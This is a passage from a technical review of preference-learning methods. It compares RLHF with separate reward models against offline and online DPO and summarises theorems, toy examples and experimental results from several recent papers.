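Developers can also keep a separate reward model and retrain it as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, used in place of human raters, labelled the policy's latest replies to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on those labels and used it to train the policy with PPO.

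In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell below zero as the policy moved far from its starting point, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even far from the starting point. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round.

The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from every round and restarting the policy from its original supervised version each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, partly because their replies had become less varied. Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy and halved the training time with no loss of performance. But they used DPO with a much stronger KL penalty, so their policies may never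 have changed as much.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving in labels. Its algorithm, developed at Google DeepMind, updates the reward model and the policy continually as new choices arrive. The reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, which the algorithm uses to select replies that would be informative to compare. On Google's Gemma models, the algorithm matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. This tenfold saving would make fresh human labels much more practical. Extrapolating from these results, Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

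The new information can also come from a stronger model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the policy and the reward model, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 gives the reward model written feedback during training.

Some methods update the reward model without any new labels. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, periodically retrained it on the old human comparisons that most resembled the policy's current replies. In a small test with GPT-2 Medium, they compared four variants with a policy whose reward model had trained on all 75,000 comparisons. Two variants beat that policy, winning 55% of the time, and the other two lost to it.

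Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, go further and update the reward model at every training step. Their reward model takes the policy's internal activations as input, along with its replies. After the reward model scores a group of replies, they train a small part of it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and GRPO, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6%. Updating only the reward model's final layer, without the activations, gave 32.0%.

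In a similar run, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. No new labels were added, so the gain must have come from better use of what the two models already contained. But the reward model trains on its own rankings, so its mistakes could reinforce themselves much as a self-judging policy's do. Huang and colleagues' dialogue runs used only 51,200 sampled replies, and a longer run would test that risk better.

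## A controlled test of why the reward model helps

A fixed reward model's labels on the policy's new replies add no new information about what people want. Yet this kind of online training usually beats offline DPO trained on the same human comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) test six explanations, and the one they favour is probably the best argument for keeping a separate reward model.

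The puzzle comes from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing data can't add information about the data's source. A reward model is a processed version of the comparisons and the base model, and offline DPO starts from both too. Sampling replies from the policy adds only randomness. Processing can also lose information. If A wins three of five comparisons with B, the fitted gap between their scores is about 0.41. The gap is the same if A wins 300 of 500, so the scores don't reflect that the second result is far more certain. By this reasoning, training a reward model first shouldn't help and could hurt.

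### When the two routes must agree

Swamy and colleagues first work out when training a separate reward model makes no difference. They treat every policy as a reward model whose score for a reply is the reply's log-probability under that policy. Offline training then searches for the policy whose scores best predict the recorded verdicts. Geometrically, it projects the data onto the set of available policies, using the KL divergence from the recorded verdicts to the predicted ones as the distance.

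Two-stage training makes two projections. It first projects the data onto the set of reward models, using the same distance. The fitted reward r implies an ideal distribution over replies, proportional to exp(r). The second projection finds the available policy π closest to that ideal, this time by the KL divergence from the policy to the ideal, which equals

log Z − (average of r(y) over replies from π) − H(π).

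As before, H(π) is the policy's entropy. Since the normalising sum Z doesn't depend on the policy, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising average reward plus entropy, which is the objective of the reinforcement learning stage.

Theorem 2.2 covers the case without a reference policy. If optimisation is exact, and the policies and reward models can express exactly the same scores, both routes have the same set of optimal policies. The same loss over the same set of functions has the same minima, so the best-fitting reward is the log-probability of the best-fitting policy. Exponentiating that reward gives back the policy, and the second projection reaches it with no error.

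Theorem 2.3 adds the reference policy and shows that RLHF with a KL penalty has the same optima as DPO. It also assumes that the available policies include both the best possible policy for DPO's loss and the best possible policy for the plain loss, which has no reference policy. The DPO optimum is the plain optimum multiplied by the reference policy and rescaled, so a set of policies could contain one without the other.

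Neither theorem needs unlimited data, unlike the consistency result of Qiu and colleagues. The assumption about equal scores is also less artificial than it sounds, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy. But both theorems concern the whole set of optima, and many policies fit sparse comparisons equally well, so the two routes may pick different ones.

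### The same data by both routes

Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both routes started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. Both also trained the policy with the DPO loss and identical settings, since using PPO for the online route would have changed the algorithm as well as the data.

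For the online route, the researchers trained a reward model from that checkpoint on the comparisons, then used it to pick the best and worst of 25 summaries per prompt for online DPO. The policy generated all the summaries in one large round before training on any of them. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 600 posts with summaries written by people. The win rates are averages over three training runs.

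| Training after the supervised stage | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not tested |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

One pass of offline DPO and one round of online DPO take the same number of gradient steps, but online DPO scored 6.4 points higher with the smaller model and 5.9 higher with the larger. For the smaller model, adding a second offline pass gained 2.5 points, while adding an online round gained 9.6. With 600 posts, sampling error in a single evaluation is about two points, so the two online results for the larger model are effectively tied. The step count excludes the reward model's training, which gives online DPO an extra pass over the human data.

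In an earlier version of the study, Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. The gap stayed roughly constant at 10 to 12 points, larger than in the final version's main results. They also found that online training was not merely exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, since an online round after offline DPO also improved a measure that combined the likelihood of the human verdicts with the KL penalty.

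### Whether fresh samples are enough

The simplest explanation is that a policy learns more from its own replies than from someone else's. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached roughly this conclusion in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained T5X models both offline and online on four public datasets, using the IPO loss. A "golden" preference model stood in for human judges. A second preference model, trained on the same comparisons as the offline policies, labelled the online replies.

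Online training generally did better at a given KL divergence from the starting model, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online, so tuning doesn't explain online training's advantage.

They then tested whether offline training suffers from narrow data, low-quality replies, inaccurate classification, the contrastive form of the loss or small policies. None of these convincingly explained the gap. Offline policies were better than online ones at telling which reply in a pair people preferred, but they wrote worse replies. Offline training did improve when its data came from a distribution close to the starting policy's own, which resembles the beginning of an online run.

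Swamy and colleagues reject this explanation by argument, without a direct experiment. They point out that the reward model's labels add no information to the comparisons and the base model, and that, given the reward model, one could compute the optimal policy without sampling from it. Both points are true, but they concern what is possible with unlimited computation. The same kind of reasoning wrongly predicts that the two routes perform equally well.

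One of Swamy and colleagues' own experiments gives some support to Tang and colleagues. The original human comparisons covered summaries from many policies, and the researchers wanted to know whether reward models simply make better use of such varied data. To test this, they built a narrower dataset in which the supervised policy wrote two summaries per post and GPT-4o chose between them. Offline DPO on this data won 56.8% of comparisons, online DPO won 58.8%, and offline DPO followed by an online round won 65.2%.

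Swamy and colleagues emphasise the last figure, because a reward model trained on narrow data still improved the offline policy by 8.4 points. But at equal numbers of gradient steps, the advantage of online DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0 when the offline data came from the policy itself. The researchers find this unsurprising, since the online run only relabelled the same kind of summaries, but the smaller gap would also be expected if fresh samples caused much of the original one. The gain from the extra online round fits either explanation, because that round used samples from the newly trained policy and there was no second offline pass to compare it with.

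### Gaps in the data and the KL penalty

Offline training might also fail because it can't control what the policy does outside the dataset. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) turned this into a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the reference policy's replies cover those of other policies. Swamy and two coauthors also worked on the later study.

Global coverage requires a constant C such that no policy gives any reply more than C times its probability under the reference policy. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO can't guarantee a good policy without global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. A real language model gives every reply some probability, so it satisfies global coverage with a finite C, but for replies of 50 tokens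 from a vocabulary of 50,000, C is at least 10²³⁵, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

Their counterexample has three replies, and the reference policy never produces the third. Suppose that DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are both only 0.1 too low. The difference between them is exactly right, so the error doesn't affect DPO's loss. But with β at 0.1, each reply's probability is too low by a factor of e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. The two replies together have only 37% of the probability and the third has the other 63%, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. Two-stage training avoids this because its KL penalty is computed on the policy's own samples.

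Song and colleagues propose HyPO, a compromise that uses the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and computes the KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled replies, so it needs no reward model. HyPO beat DPO on Reddit summaries and on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2, so part of the benefit of online training comes from the penalty alone.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but think it can't be the whole explanation. Adding such a penalty to DPO hasn't fully closed the gap in earlier studies. SimPO does well without any reference policy, and online methods also do better on some agent tasks where staying close to the reference policy matters little. These points are reasonable, but their other argument, that both routes in their experiment used the same regulariser, is much weaker. According to Song and colleagues, how well the same formula controls the policy depends on which replies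 it is applied to, and the replies were what differed between the two routes.

### Easier optimisation and better generalisation

Online training could work better because its optimisation problem is easier. Swamy and colleagues consider this unlikely when both routes use the same loss for the same number of steps. But redundant data can sometimes save computation. Filling in a few more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, even if the original clues already allowed only one solution. The policy's newly labelled replies might help in the same way.

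To test this, the researchers added prompts from the supervised fine-tuning dataset, nearly tripling the number of pairs for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Additional redundant samples therefore don't help much, at least beyond the first 93,000.

There is better evidence that reward models generalise more accurately than policies do. The researchers trained three kinds of scorer on the same comparisons and measured the likelihood each assigned to preference judgments it hadn't seen, where chance would be 0.5.

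| Scorer | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Policy's log-probability, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Each scorer then chose the best of up to 25 summaries from a policy. When there were enough summaries to choose from, ranking the three scorers by the win rates of their choices gave the same order as the table.

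The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, since the separate reward model was trained with ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the other two. The likelihoods also depend on the gap between two replies' scores as well as their order. But choosing the best summary depends only on the order, so scale alone doesn't explain the difference.

Swamy and colleagues therefore don't reject this explanation, but they object that it leaves unexplained why a reward model should generalise better than a policy built from the same network and trained on the same data.

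### Judging as the simpler problem

Their own answer is that judging a reply is often simpler than writing one, which computer scientists call a generation-verification gap. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, whereas filling one in can take an hour. The conjecture that P ≠ NP implies that for some problems, checking a solution is fundamentally easier than finding one.

A toy example shows how this could affect a language model. Suppose a reply consists of three digits, and people like replies whose digits add up to 20. A judge only has to add the three digits, but a writer has to choose the first digit before the other two exist, and the best choice depends on how many endings would work. A reply that starts with 0 can't reach 20. One that starts with 2 can reach it only if both remaining digits are 9, while one that starts with 9 has eight successful endings.

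Swamy and colleagues also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, even when the network is large enough to represent either. A good deal of evidence supports this, though researchers disagree about the reason. If the assumption holds, the reward model quickly finds a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for that rule. The procedure effectively searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, so it needs less data to choose well than offline DPO, which searches among all policies.

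Theorem 3.1 formalises this. For any subset of reward models whose optimal policies are available, two-stage training restricted to that subset gives the same result as maximum-likelihood training restricted to those policies. The theorem shows what a restriction to simple rewards would achieve, but it doesn't prove that training a real reward model imposes one.

The hypothesis would reconcile the experiment with the data processing inequality. The comparisons contain at least as much information as the reward model, but a learner with limited data may extract more of that information by learning the simpler function first.

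### Why a DPO policy has to learn a Q-function

This raises an obvious objection. DPO's derivation shows that a reward and its optimal policy determine each other, so it isn't clear why one should be harder to learn. The reason, according to Swamy and colleagues, is that the policy's token probabilities encode a Q-function. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of taking an action now, allowing for everything that could follow. For a language model, the action is the next token, and the version that matters here is

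Q(text so far, next token) = log of the sum of exp(r(y)) over every reply y that continues from there.

If we ignore the reference policy, the optimal policy chooses each token with probability proportional to exp(Q). In the three-digit example, a reply scores 5 if its digits add up to 20 and 0 otherwise.

| First digit | Endings that reach 20 | Q | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 100 | 4.61 | 1.6% |
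| 2 | 1 of 100 | 5.51 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 4 of 100 | 6.54 | 10.9% |
| 9 | 8 of 100 | 7.15 | 20.3% |

To get these probabilities right, the policy must in effect count the successful endings for each first digit. A separate reward model doesn't have to do this, because it scores the whole reply. DPO's implicit reward is a sum of one term per token, so fitting it means fitting the Q-function directly from human comparisons.

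Two-stage training can't avoid the counting altogether, since the final policy still has to choose a first digit. But the policy can learn this from as many samples as the developer's budget allows, because the reward model scores each one. The scarce human comparisons are needed only to teach the addition.

### Two tasks where the advantage should disappear

Before testing the hypothesis, the researchers looked for signs that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They had reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters choose the best of up to 25 summaries. A larger reward model barely changed the win rate, whether the policy had 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, but a larger policy raised it a lot. They conclude that a small network is enough to represent the reward. However, Gao and colleagues got better results from larger reward models. Perhaps 1.4 billion parameters are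 enough for Reddit summaries, or perhaps the larger models needed more comparisons than the dataset contained.

If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this condition in two ways.

In one experiment, the models wrote summaries of only two words. When a response is a single token, Q equals the reward because nothing follows that token, so learning a reward first should help little when responses are very short. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs, the reference summaries and the final verdicts. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and an extra online round raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same step on full-length summaries.

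The other task used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference summary. The model isn't given that reference, so an accurate reward model would have to predict the reference summary for every post, and a model that could do this could write the summary itself. Offline DPO scored 0.354. An online round barely changed the score, to 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it slightly, to 0.358.

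Both results match the prediction, and the researchers deserve credit for looking for cases where their preferred method should fail. But other explanations predict similar results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, which should also narrow the gap under Song and colleagues' theory. Twenty-five two-word samples may also contain many duplicates, leaving the reward model few distinct summaries to choose between.

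In the ROUGE-L experiment, the offline pairs were the best and worst of 25 summaries from the supervised policy. They already resembled a round of online data, which Tang and colleagues found helpful. A reward that depends on an unseen text is also nearly impossible to learn, and a bad reward model shouldn't help under any theory.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute with more data. It implies that the two routes should converge once there are enough comparisons to determine the best policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of convergence as they varied the dataset size, and suggest that human data for summarisation is still far from that point. They may well be right, but almost any gap at a practical scale would fit that explanation. They say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. Nearly all of their evidence comes from one summarisation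 dataset and models that were small by 2025 standards.

### A policy that can judge without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They agree that DPO's implicit reward often generalises worse than a separate reward model, but dispute that this is because a policy has to learn to generate responses.

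They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct reply at least δ above every incorrect one while the probability of a correct reply rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). When δ and β are both 1, this limit is about 2.7. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the trained policy's implicit reward could rank every correct solution above every incorrect one, and the policy might still solve the problem only about once in 370 million attempts.

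Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no efficient general method of finding one is known. Starting from Pythia-1B, the researchers trained a separate reward model and an implicit one to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the separate one 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward model produced no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

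The three-digit example shows how this is possible. Suppose a policy chooses its first two digits at random, then strongly favours whichever last digit brings the total to 20. Compared with a policy that chooses all three digits at random, it makes every correct reply more likely and no incorrect reply more likely, so the implicit reward ranks every correct reply above every incorrect one. But 64% of the time, the first two digits are too small for any last digit to bring the total to 20. If the policy chooses its last digit with the optimal probabilities, it succeeds in about 34% of attempts, compared with 85% for the fully optimal policy.

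This policy hasn't learned the full Q-function, because its ranking is perfect but its score gaps are the wrong size. With enough noisy human verdicts, DPO's loss would still be lower for the optimal policy, so Swamy and colleagues' mathematical point about the optimum holds. Their explanation of why implicit rewards generalise worse looks weaker, because the Hamiltonian task has a large generation-verification gap and the implicit reward did slightly better on it.

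Razin, Lin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the two kinds of model handle the wording of replies. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply, which tends to be similar for replies with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens, so raising it for one reply may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models were more accurate than implicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the replies. On mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds of model, the implicit ones did as well or better.

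This may explain the difference in accuracy that Swamy and colleagues found, but it can't fully replace their hypothesis. The Hamiltonian policy judged routes almost perfectly but still couldn't generate one. A policy can therefore fit the comparisons well and still generate poor outputs, as Tang and colleagues also found.

### Evidence from reasoning tasks

Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of online training to grow on tasks that require longer planning, such as long conversations and work by AI agents. No one seems to have repeated their matched comparison on such tasks, but several later studies of reasoning test parts of the idea.

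*ReSyn* (2026), which uses language models to create training problems, supports the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model either solved each new problem to provide the correct answer or wrote rules for checking answers. Reinforcement learning with the checking rules raised accuracy fastest and gave the best final results. This makes sense because a model can write a checker for a problem it can't solve. But the checkers are programs, so the result provides little evidence about learning a reward from human choices.

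*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) suggests that a reward model may need to be more capable than the policy. A 32-billion-parameter reward model trained on the replies of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy improved that policy. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on its own replies brought no further improvement. Swamy and colleagues' reward models, however, helped policies of their own size. Either mathematics is harder to judge than summaries, or a reward model's ability matters in a way that their summarisation task didn't reveal.

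Some researchers also dispute that reasoning needs online training. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) presents offline reinforcement learning as a strong alternative for mathematics. The model generates solutions once, and developers can reuse them in many training runs. The best solutions in the fixed set usually limit what a model can learn this way, though the report argues that this limit matters less for language models.

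Offline preference training also has difficulty when good and bad solutions share long stretches of reasoning, as *TPO* reported. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes this to interference between the updates that favour the good solution and those that suppress the bad one. An online method could therefore do better on long reasoning tasks even if judging a solution were no easier than writing one.

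## When each layout wins: limits of the reward model and of the policy

Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO and two-stage training reach the same optimum when the policies and the reward models can express the same scores. Real models often don't meet this condition. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model only 6 billion. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows which method does better when one of the two models is too limited.

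### Four cases with unlimited data

The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. It measures a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, which is what both methods are supposed to maximise. A reward model is adequate if it can represent the true reward, and a policy is adequate if it can represent the ideal policy for that reward. Otherwise, the reward model or policy is misspecified.

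| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy adequate** | Equal, and both ideal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy too weak** | Two-stage training at least as good | Either can win; if both models can express the same scores, they tie, and online DPO can beat both |

When the reward model and the policy are both adequate, RLHF recovers the true reward and then learns the optimal policy for it, while DPO learns the same policy directly.

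A small example from the proofs shows what happens otherwise. People like replies A and B equally. Each has a true reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each reply a probability of one third, and β is 1. An ideal policy would split almost all its probability between A and B, for a net value of 11.6.

Now suppose the policy is too weak to do that. It has one adjustable number, x, between −4 and 4. Raising x moves A's log-probability above C's by x/2 and moves B's below C's by the same amount. An adequate reward model learns scores of 12 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C, and this policy then does best by setting x to 4 (or, by symmetry, −4). At x = 4, A gets a probability of 0.87 and C only 0.12, for a net value of 9.9. The policy nearly stops producing B, which people like just as much as A, because it has no other way to avoid C.

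DPO leaves x at zero, for a net value of 8, because comparisons of A with C push x up, comparisons of B with C push it down equally hard, and comparisons of A with B favour zero. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO gets stuck at the same point, even with a sampling method designed to make it follow the true objective.

The same conflict hurts two-stage training when the reward model is the restricted one. If the policy can take any form but the reward model must score C exactly halfway between A and B, the pushes cancel again. The reward model then gives all three replies the same score, and the policy stays identical to the reference. DPO, which has no such restriction, reaches the ideal value of 11.6.

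When the reward model and the policy are too weak in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO fit the same scores and produce the same policy, but online DPO can still do better. If the rewards change to 24 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C, and the policy stays restricted, offline DPO settles at an x of about 1.5, for a net value of 15.6, because the comparisons of B with C keep x low. As an online policy produces more of A and less of B, it samples fewer of those comparisons, so x rises to 4 and the net value to 20.3.

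This online DPO learns from true preferences between its new replies, so it resembles repeated human labelling rather than relabelling by a frozen reward model. Refitting the reward model on new comparisons might help two-stage training in a similar way.

These proofs show that a gap can exist, but some of the gaps are tiny. In one construction, a more flexible reward model fits people's choices better but leads a constrained policy to a result about five millionths of a point worse than DPO's.

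Shi and colleagues also tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. As predicted, two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost to it when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the more limited of the two.

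When the reward model and the policy were both adequate, two-stage training began to outperform online DPO as the researchers increased the scale of the rewards. Online DPO's loss approximates the true objective well only while its errors in the reward gaps are small, and larger rewards make larger errors possible. For stability, the experiments used a regression on reward differences instead of PPO, so the results don't reflect any problems that PPO itself might cause.

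### When the mix of comparisons decides the outcome

A weak policy causes another problem for DPO, which Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe geometrically. They prove that, with unlimited data, DPO chooses the implicit reward that minimises

sum over pairs of n(pair) · KL(true choice probabilities, predicted choice probabilities),

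where n(pair) is how often people compared that pair. If the policy can represent the true reward, every term is zero and the counts don't matter. If it can't, the counts determine which errors DPO tolerates.

Their example again has three replies and a policy that can raise A only by lowering B, and the reverse. The true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With β at 1 and no limit on how far the policy can move, the results are:

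| Training | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between B and C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Two-stage training with an adequate reward model | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

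If almost all the comparisons are between B and C, DPO correctly learns that B is better than C. But this policy can only make B more likely by making A, the best reply, less likely. A becomes the rarest reply, and the average reward falls below its starting value. The labels are accurate and unlimited, so cleaner data wouldn't help. An adequate reward model can score each reply separately, so the mix of comparisons doesn't matter as long as each reply appears often enough.

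This is worse than likelihood displacement, where the preferred reply loses probability but usually still gains on the rejected one. It also shows that good coverage isn't enough for DPO. The reference policy gives every reply a probability of one third, which easily satisfies Song and colleagues' global coverage condition.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each recorded reply. These numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. A constraint keeps them from absorbing the rest by requiring that, to a first approximation, they don't change the direction in which the reward would push the policy in two-stage training.

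In the example, the constraint forces A and B to have the same adjustment. If each gets 1.5 and C gets 0, and the policy puts A's log-probability 0.5 above C's and B's 0.5 below C's, the combined scores for A, B and C are exactly 2, 1 and 0. These scores fit every comparison, so the mix no longer matters. The average reward is 1.20, still less than the 1.42 from two-stage training, because the two methods agree only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to its reference. With β at 10, two-stage training would move A's log-probability 0.053 above C's, and AuxDPO would move it 0.050 above.

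The researchers tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Before this training, the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback's general preference data, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects listed, including law and history, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO.

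A 14-point gain on knowledge questions from general preference data is surprisingly large, and part of it may come from following the answer format better. The main comparisons are only with DPO and two of its variants, so they don't test whether AuxDPO approaches two-stage training, which is what it was designed to do.

AuxDPO also has a theoretical problem. A language model usually has far more parameters than there are recorded replies, so unless the gradients of those replies are linearly dependent, the constraint is satisfied exactly only when every adjustment is zero, which makes AuxDPO the same as ordinary DPO. In practice, the method uses a penalty that allows small violations, so its gains may depend on how strict that penalty is.

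### When a simple reward needs fewer comparisons

With limited data, DPO can be at a disadvantage even if both models are adequate. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. Shi and colleagues prove something similar for a case they construct.

In their example, a reply consists of two tokens. The first token has d features, but only k of them affect its reward, so the reward is sparse. The second token's contribution depends on a single feature. A reward model therefore needs to learn only k non-zero weights for the first token. A DPO policy has to choose the first token using its Q-function, which also includes the value of whatever might come second. The researchers design the features so that this value depends on all d features of the first token, so the Q-function is not sparse.

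They measure error as the average squared mistake in the score gaps between recorded pairs. With n comparisons and constants dropped, the bounds are

reward model: k · log d / n,

DPO: d / n.

Shi and colleagues cite Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), who found that an effective reward model may need only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At those percentages, with 4,096 features (the width of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model), the reward model's bound is lower than DPO's by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9. This advantage would disappear if more than about 12% of the features mattered.

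The proof needs strong assumptions. The reward must be linear in the features, and both methods must start with the correct weights for the second token. Every reply in the data must repeat its first token, and the comparisons must vary about equally in every direction of the feature space. Most importantly, the reward model's training must restrict it to k features. Searching thousands of features for the best set of k is impractical, and ordinary reward model training doesn't include such a search.

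Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical substitute that penalises the absolute size of the weights. Its bound is √(k · log d / n), which falls more slowly as data accumulates. But their proof that DPO can't beat d/n applies only when n is at least around d², or 17 million comparisons in this example. At that size, the practical method's bound is 40 to 50 times higher than DPO's. The advantage is therefore proven only for the impractical search, although the practical method may do much better than its bound.

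In a test with real data, they trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for which reply was better overall and once with labels for which was safer. With both kinds of label, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. This supports the claim that reward models need less data, but not the sparsity explanation in particular, because they used an ordinary reward model with nothing to make its weights sparse.

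### Why new wording confuses an implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues object that the sparsity result requires unusual reward models and an estimation method tailored to one particular reward. Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend on exact wording, and a simplified case shows how this works.

Suppose a model trains on one pair in which "Yes" beats "No", and its internal representations stay fixed. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of those two tokens, so training changes the output vectors of "Yes" and "No" and no others. "Sure" and "Nope" keep the same odds relative to each other, so their implicit rewards are equal. A separate reward model learns a direction in the space of representations, from "No" towards "Yes". If the representation of "Sure" lies further in that direction than that of "Nope", "Sure" gets the higher score.

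The general theorem covers any training set of one-token replies that both kinds of model can fit. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit reward is right exactly half the time, however long the training lasts. The separate reward model can do better if its representations put similar replies close together.

With longer replies, the implicit reward can do worse than chance, because raising it for one phrase can lower it for a paraphrase. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original replies perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the separate reward models still ranked them correctly every time, but the implicit rewards did so only about 2% of the time.

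The gap was smaller on public preference data, where the average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Paraphrased or translated replies | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
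| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Shi and colleagues cite these results as evidence that DPO learns rewards less well, but the results only partly support this. When models trained on general chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit reward scored ten points higher, and neither the sparsity argument nor the argument about wording explains why.

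Razin, Lin and colleagues also ruled out two other possible causes. An implicit reward uses the model's internal state at every token, whereas a separate reward model normally uses only the state at the last token. But separate reward models that used the state at every token didn't have the same weakness. Taking the reference policy out of the implicit reward didn't remove the weakness.

Their diagnosis doesn't include a new loss function. The most direct response is to keep a separate reward model when new replies will express familiar ideas in different words, as most of a chat model's replies do. Including several wordings of each reply in the training data might also help DPO. A separate reward model is also better suited to later reinforcement learning, because small gaps between the scores of good and bad replies give a weak training signal, and in these tests its gaps were larger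 relative to the overall spread of its scores.

### Rereading the earlier comparisons

Published comparisons disagree about whether DPO or PPO is better, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the studies fall under different cases in their table. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO at writing positive film reviews. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three passes over the data.

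This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that trained on the true reward. The table rules out such a result only because it assumes perfect optimisation.

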